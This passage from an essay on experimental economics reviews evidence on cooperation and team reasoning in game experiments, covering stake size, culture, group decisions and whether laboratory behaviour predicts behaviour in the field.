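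Contestants who promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. But their opponents were no more likely to split, and if anything slightly less likely (*p* = 0.053). Conditional cooperators and Sugden's team reasoners should respond to assurance, so one would expect the opposite from them. Perhaps contestants didn't realise how informative a promise was, or some saw it as a chance to take the whole jackpot.

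Among 20-year-olds on the show, men were about 22 percentage points less likely to split than women, but older men were more cooperative, and at the oldest ages men split more often than women. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, students were about as likely to split as other contestants. This suggests that some of the differences between student and adult samples may be due to age.

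Controlled experiments with different stakes have mostly used simpler games. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies with 3,233 participants. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Larger sums had almost no effect on the share people offered in this game (*d* = 0.02). In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller share when the sum was larger, by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the effect was stronger when the sums differed more.

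An average effect near zero could hide an effect at very high stakes. In one ultimatum experiment in northeast India, the sum ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410), and people offered a smaller share of the largest sum. A 2016 survey by Karagözoğlu and a co-author found no clear overall pattern. Larney and colleagues also mention a public goods experiment by Martin Kocher and co-authors, in which higher stakes had no effect on cooperation. That experiment is more relevant to choosing for the group, because players in ultimatum and dictator games divide a fixed sum and gain nothing jointly from cooperating, except by avoiding a rejection.

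### Different countries, and different parts of one city

People bargain generously outside rich countries too. In ultimatum games in industrialized societies, people offer 40 to 50 percent of the money on average. Joseph Henrich and co-authors also ran these games in small-scale societies. Standard theory predicts that people will offer next to nothing. Larney and colleagues report that this did not happen in any of the societies, although offers in the small-scale ones were sometimes lower. This is only indirect evidence of concern for others, though, because a selfish person will also make a decent offer if they fear that a low one will be rejected.

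Institutions may explain some of the differences between countries. *Macro-Level Institutions and Micro-Level Economic Behavior* (2024) combines data from 1,126 laboratory experiments in 51 countries and reports more pro-social behaviour where government is more effective. This is a correlation, so effective government may encourage people to cooperate, cooperative people may make government more effective, or something else may cause both.

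The effect of changing the rules can also vary between countries. In some public goods games, players can pay to reduce the earnings of people who contribute too little. Balliet and Van Lange reviewed 83 studies of such punishment, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people trust each other. The size of an effect measured in one country may therefore not hold in another, even if its direction does.

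Comparisons between countries can also mislead if they use only one group of people from each. In *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City* (Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill, 2011), randomly selected residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne played dictator games. On average, people in the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half of the money, while those in the deprived one gave about a tenth. That gap is about twice as large as the one between students and non-students in Oxford. An experiment in only one of these neighbourhoods would have given a poor estimate for the city, and a worse one for Britain.

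Coordination may depend on the country for a different reason. Two people who both ask what is best for the pair still need to notice the same things. The Sears Tower is a good meeting place for two people who know Chicago, but not if one of them has never heard of the tower. If two strangers from different countries failed to coordinate, they might both care about the pair but lack a common focal point.

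### When each player is a group

Companies, governments and families often make decisions jointly, but most experiments study individuals. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of research on groups whose members share the same payoff and must agree on a choice. In most games, groups came closer than individuals to what standard theory predicts for selfish players. They usually defected more often in prisoner's dilemmas, stopped earlier in Centipede games and contributed less to public goods. The result for prisoner's dilemmas also held in Japan.

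Researchers have proposed that groups may defect more than individuals because members encourage each other's greed, expect another group to be greedy, or feel less accountable for a joint decision. One experiment compared three games to separate greed from fear. Greed is a reason to defect in Chicken, fear is a reason to defect in a Stag Hunt, and both are reasons to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Groups were more competitive than individuals in all three games. The difference was about the same in Chicken and the Stag Hunt and significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that both motives matter.

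The way a group reaches agreement can also make it less cooperative than its members. In another experiment, a single member who wanted to defect got the whole group to defect more than half the time.

A group that defects may still be reasoning as a team, but only about its own members. When two groups of three play a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns the most for a group's own three members, while mutual cooperation is best for all six players. If groups reason this way, they should do better when what is best for them is also best for everyone. In an experiment with six coordination games, teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more as a result.

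But groups might show the same pattern just because they understand games better. Kugler and colleagues point out that members can correct each other's mistakes and work out the rules together. This would help them see that defecting earns more in a prisoner's dilemma and which outcome is best in a coordination game. If so, some of individuals' cooperation is due to confusion.

Dictator games are simple enough that understanding should matter little, but experiments comparing groups with individuals in these games have conflicting results. In one experiment, groups of three who discussed the decision by computer gave less than individuals. In another, pairs who talked face to face tended to give more. The pairs also had to collect their payment at the front of the room, so they may have worried more about what others would think of them.

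## Does group-oriented choice in the laboratory predict behaviour outside it?

Laboratory behaviour could predict behaviour elsewhere in three ways. People might cooperate about as often outside the laboratory as in it. A change that raises cooperation in an experiment, such as letting people talk first, might also raise it elsewhere. Or the individuals who cooperate with strangers in games might also be the ones who cooperate at work or in shops. Any of these could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

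### How much people cooperate

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that experiments often exaggerate people's willingness to make sacrifices for others. In their model, a person chooses the action *a* that gives the highest value of

*M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the satisfaction from money, and *v* is the amount at stake. *M* is the moral satisfaction or discomfort that an action brings. It also depends on how strong the social norm against the action is (*n*) and how closely other people are watching (*s*). Suppose defecting earns a player £1 more, but feels as bad as losing 70 pence when nobody is watching and as bad as losing £1.30 in front of an experimenter. This player will cooperate in the laboratory and defect outside it when nobody is watching, even though their values are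 the same in both places.

Being watched seems to affect how much people give. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman and co-authors ran a dictator game with $10. Under normal conditions, 46 percent of people gave at least $3, but only 16 percent did so when the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. Other researchers' data cast doubt on this result, and elaborate secrecy may itself lead people to think the experimenter expects selfishness. In 2004, List and three co-authors found a similar effect with a one-shot public good, which is closer to choosing for a group than a dictator game is. More people contributed when their decisions were less anonymous. To hide individual decisions, the researchers told people, for instance, to answer "no" if they had decided not to contribute or if their mother was born in the first half of the year, so a "no" didn't reveal what someone had decided.

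The best-known comparison with a real market comes from List's 2006 experiments with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show without telling the dealers they were in an experiment. These dealers supplied high quality only when their reputation depended on it. When they thought a buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to return, quality had little relation to price.

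This is good evidence that the dealers' fairness depended on the setting, but weaker evidence about choosing for the group. A card has a market price, so a dealer who hands over a better one loses roughly what the buyer gains. A team reasoner who wants to maximise the pair's total therefore has no particular reason to hand over the better card.

Levitt and List discuss two other studies that are closer to the subject. One looked at a British fruit farm where workers' pay depended on how much they picked compared with others, so anyone who worked harder reduced their colleagues' pay. Workers held back when they could see how much the others were picking, but not when they couldn't. Levitt and List conclude that pure altruism can't be the cause. Sugden's version of team reasoning could be, since workers who can see others holding back have some assurance that the plan is working. But they can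 also punish colleagues who pick too much, and fear of punishment would have the same effect.

The other study, from 2004, compared a laboratory dilemma with a similar one in a restaurant, where diners who split the bill can order expensive dishes that the others help pay for. Students in the laboratory were reluctant to impose costs on others, but students from the same population showed no sign of cooperation in the restaurant. The researchers suspected that some of the laboratory cooperation came from confusion and the unfamiliar task, as confusion also seems to produce cooperation in public goods games.

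Experimenters also limit what people can do. In an ordinary dictator game, the least generous option is to give nothing. When dictators could also take up to $10 from the other person, they gave little. In another experiment, most of the people who shared didn't want to, since they avoided the game when they could, and some paid to do so. Players in a laboratory prisoner's dilemma usually can't walk away or look for a better partner.

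Levitt and List's other reasons for expecting exaggeration have less support. The effect of larger stakes varies from game to game. Volunteers may be unusually eager to please a researcher. Dealers who refused to join List's laboratory experiment did seem less fair at the card show than those who agreed, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dictator games, students whom researchers approached during a class gave more than students who had volunteered, the opposite of what one would expect if volunteers were especially generous.

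A bigger problem may be that most games in this literature take only a few minutes. In a field experiment by Uri Gneezy and List, workers who received unexpectedly generous pay worked considerably harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder over the following days. So even people who sincerely choose for the group in a short game might not keep it up for a week.

### Whether theories and effects carry over

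Cooperation rates from the laboratory are therefore a poor guide to cooperation rates elsewhere. Defenders of experiments mostly reply that measuring those rates was never the main purpose. Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, point out that the laboratory lets researchers change one cause while holding the others fixed, which is hard to do in a firm or a market. They also deny that field evidence is automatically more general. They write an outcome as

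*Y* = *f*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>N</sub>),

where each *X* is one of its causes. Changing *X*<sub>1</sub> has the same effect everywhere only if its contribution simply adds to that of the other causes and grows in a straight line. Otherwise, its effect depends on the values of the rest. A card show fixes those at one set of values and a laboratory at another. To predict what would happen in a third place, such as a fishing village, one needs a theory of how the causes combine, wherever the data came from.

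Falk and Heckman add that people often watch each other outside the laboratory too, and that experimenters can vary anonymity and most of the other factors Levitt and List name.

This defence works best for experiments that test a theory. In the first of Colman and colleagues' abstract games, standard theory gives no reason to choose C, yet 53 percent of players chose it. That counts against the theory as an account of how people choose, even if far fewer would do the same in a shop. The defence doesn't justify using the 53 percent to estimate how often people choose this way outside the laboratory.

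Colin Camerer makes a similar argument in a 2015 handbook chapter, which Guala reviews in *Experimental Methodology on the Move* (2016). Camerer also compared results in more than 20 cases where researchers had matched a laboratory experiment with a similar field setting, and found problems in only two. List and Omar Al-Ubaydli dispute this in the same handbook, including Camerer's reading of the card-dealer data.

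Guala accepts that laboratory results often hold in similar settings but asks how similar a setting has to be. Economists routinely apply their findings to situations very different from the experiment, and matched comparisons can't justify that. He also doubts that one can separate testing a theory from applying it, because researchers choose which theories to test partly by where they hope to use them, and team reasoning would be of little interest if it occurred only in the laboratory.

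The direction of a laboratory effect may carry over to other settings better than its size. In the same handbook, Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund claim that there is no evidence of effects reversing outside the laboratory. But a 2012 review by the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell, which covered 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses, did find reversals. According to the summary quoted in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), results from industrial and organisational psychology carried over most reliably, while effects from social psychology laboratories changed sign most often.

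Most of social psychology isn't about economic games, so this doesn't refute Kessler and Vesterlund. A weak effect can also change sign by chance. Mitchell found that large laboratory effects held up better, which gives some reason to expect that discussion before a dilemma will also help outside the laboratory, and less reason to expect much from the small effect of arbitrary group labels.

### Whether the same people cooperate in both places

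To find out whether games identify cooperative people, researchers have to observe the same people both in a game and outside it. In 2011, Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt published a study of people who fish for a living in north-eastern Brazil. The participants played a public goods game, and the researchers measured their fishing equipment. Nets with a wider mesh and shrimp traps with larger holes let young animals escape, which benefits everyone who depends on the same water. People who contributed more in the game used equipment with larger openings. So did people who were more patient in a separate experiment, as one would expect, because anyone who spares a young shrimp may catch it later.

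In a 2010 study, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld used an experiment to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Groups with a larger share managed their forests more successfully, partly because conditional cooperators spent more time guarding against overuse. The study compared groups, so this doesn't show that a person who cooperated in the game also behaved well in the forest. The influence could also run the other way, if living in a well-run group teaches people to match what others give.

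Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, count both papers among seven that found significant correlations between behaviour in games and in the field, but they also list five that found none and 14 with mixed results. For instance, Susan Laury and Laura Taylor estimated people's altruism from a public goods game and found that it had little relation to their donations to a real tree-planting organisation.

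Most of these studies compared one game with one kind of behaviour. A correlation is easy to publish, but researchers who find none may conclude that they picked the wrong behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore had the same people play seven one-shot games and then face an apparently unrelated request outside the laboratory. Their 363 participants, mostly current and former students in London, came in on three days of the same week and played the games on the second. The games included dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a public goods game in which four people each had £10 and the experimenters doubled the common pot before dividing it.

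On the third day, participants collected £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant on their way out. Each received one of five requests.

| Request | People | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

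The researchers compared eight decisions in the games with these five behaviours and with a combined measure of donations. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, between sending money in the trust game and giving to the children's charity. One would expect two or three by chance. Decisions in different games were often correlated, so people weren't choosing at random in the laboratory. Contributions in the public goods game were also weakly correlated, below 0.2, with people's own reports of how often they had helped others.

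These results rule out a strong link between the games and the requests, but the samples were too small to rule out a weak one. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.14, a study of that size would detect it about one time in six. The combined measure of donations covered about 180 people, which raises the chance to just under half.

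The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), reaches the same conclusion about the experiment. It also includes a meta-analysis of earlier studies, in which 39.7 percent of correlations were significant and the average correlation was 0.14. At that size, how someone played accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in how people behave outside the laboratory. The estimate of 0.14 is realistic, but the true figure is probably lower if researchers tended to publish the correlations they found and leave out the rest.

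People can be more generous in the laboratory than outside it, even when those who give more in one setting tend to give more in the other. Benz and Meier found this when they compared people's gifts in an experiment with their gifts to the same charities in ordinary life. The two were correlated, but people who had never given to the charities before gave 60 percent of their money in the experiment.

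Making the laboratory task more like the outside one can greatly raise the correlation between behaviour in the two. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested four versions of a dictator game. A few days later, in a university square, the same participants met someone collecting for a different charity. Each correlation in the table is based on about 100 people.

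| Decision in the laboratory | Average gift | Correlation with later donation |
|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| Share €5 with a charity | €2.24 | 0.18 |
| Share €5 earned by working, with a charity | €1.34 | 0.58 |
| Give earned money to a charity collector at the door | €1.21 | 0.65 |

Changing the recipient to a charity didn't improve predictions of donations in the square, but having people earn the money first did. However, the last version is almost the same act as the donation in the square, so it mainly predicts whether someone who gives to one charity collector will give to another. None of the changes improved predictions of whether people would look up volunteering opportunities a few weeks later. People may also have remembered what they did at the laboratory door and tried to be consistent in the square. A control group that had not played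 the game gave similar amounts on average, but comparing averages can't show whether individuals were repeating their earlier choices.

The London experiment and the charity experiments mainly test kindness. Carrying a stranger's boxes isn't part of a joint plan, and its value doesn't depend on what anyone else chooses. The Brazilian and Ethiopian studies are more relevant to group-optimal choice, because the state of the fishery or forest depended on many people's combined decisions. That may be why a public goods game predicted behaviour there, but two successful studies chosen from a mixed literature aren't enough to show this.

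Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, describe the question as largely unresolved, partly because economists haven't agreed on which behaviour each game should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla searched leading journals for the behaviours that researchers had in mind when they used these games. Only nine of the papers that used public goods games named any setting outside the laboratory, and three of those mentioned how groups and teams work together. If researchers chose in advance which behaviour each game should predict, it would be harder to explain away a failed prediction or pick out a successful one afterwards. The paper's guide to matching games with behaviours doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma or coordination games, which provide much of the evidence for team reasoning.

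### Why team reasoning is hard to find in ordinary life

Even a strong correlation with field behaviour wouldn't show that people were reasoning as a team. A fisher who uses a wide mesh may be asking what is best for everyone on the lake, or may be protecting next year's catch, avoiding trouble with neighbours, or using the net their parents used. Levitt and List similarly point out that a firm that treats its workers well may simply be maximizing profit.

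Researchers also rarely know the payoffs outside the laboratory. In an experiment, they can calculate which combination of choices is best for the group and what each person gives up by choosing it. To do the same for the lake, they would need to know how much a wider mesh reduces today's catch, how many more fish survive, and who will catch them later. Without this information, they can't tell whether fishers who use a wide mesh are making a sacrifice for the group or benefiting themselves.

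Norms are even harder to separate from team reasoning, because following many of them means doing what is best for the group. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and co-authors ran public goods games in small-scale societies, the Orma of Kenya likened the game to *harambee*, their custom of contributing to projects the community has decided on, such as a school or road, and gave generously. A household may follow such a custom without thinking about what the group should do, even though the people who started it may have done so.

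The Orma seem to have brought a habit from outside into the game. If other people do the same, their behaviour in the laboratory and the field might match only because they followed the same habit in both.

Anonymous experiments could also understate how often people think as a group, because they remove faces, conversation, shared history and any prospect of meeting again. Levitt and List accept that the laboratory may therefore underestimate concern for others among relatives, close friends and comrades-in-arms. The effect on team reasoning could be large. In the costly prisoner's dilemma used earlier to illustrate Bacharach's model, players who identify with the group cooperate only if the chance of identifying, ω, is above one half. If the cues of ordinary life raised ω from 0.4 to 0.6, cooperation would rise from zero to 60 percent.

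But the laboratory also makes some aspects of team reasoning easier. The instructions describe two people as players in the same game and list what both will get from every combination of choices, so the best joint outcome is easy to see. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have no such list. Removing social cues and showing the joint payoffs could have opposite effects, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

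### What a field test would have to hold fixed

A convincing test would need strangers who will not meet again, choices that nobody can observe, and payoffs that the participants understand. It would also have to control what people expect of each other. For example, visitors to a large festival could each receive a voucher, which they can either cash for £5 or pass on to another visitor, who receives £8. If two visitors pass their vouchers to each other, they get £8 each instead of £5, but each would earn £5 more by keeping the voucher, whatever the other does.

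The researchers could truthfully tell everyone that most earlier visitors had passed on their vouchers. This would give Sugden's players some assurance and make expectations more alike. In the same message, the researchers could describe some pairs as members of the same group, such as supporters of one team, and not mention membership to others. Other visitors would face the same choice about a person who had no voucher to pass on. If shared membership increased giving only when both people had a voucher, a general increase in kindness towards fellow members couldn't explain this.

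Reciprocity could still explain why a visitor passes on the voucher, because the visitor might expect a favour from a fellow member in return. A field version of a coordination task, such as Gintis's number game, would avoid this problem but couldn't show whether people would give anything up for the group.

Both designs would also leave the researchers unsure why people chose as they did. They could ask participants to explain their choices, or to write to a partner as van Elten and Penczynski's players did, but this would make participants aware that they were being studied, which the field test was meant to avoid.
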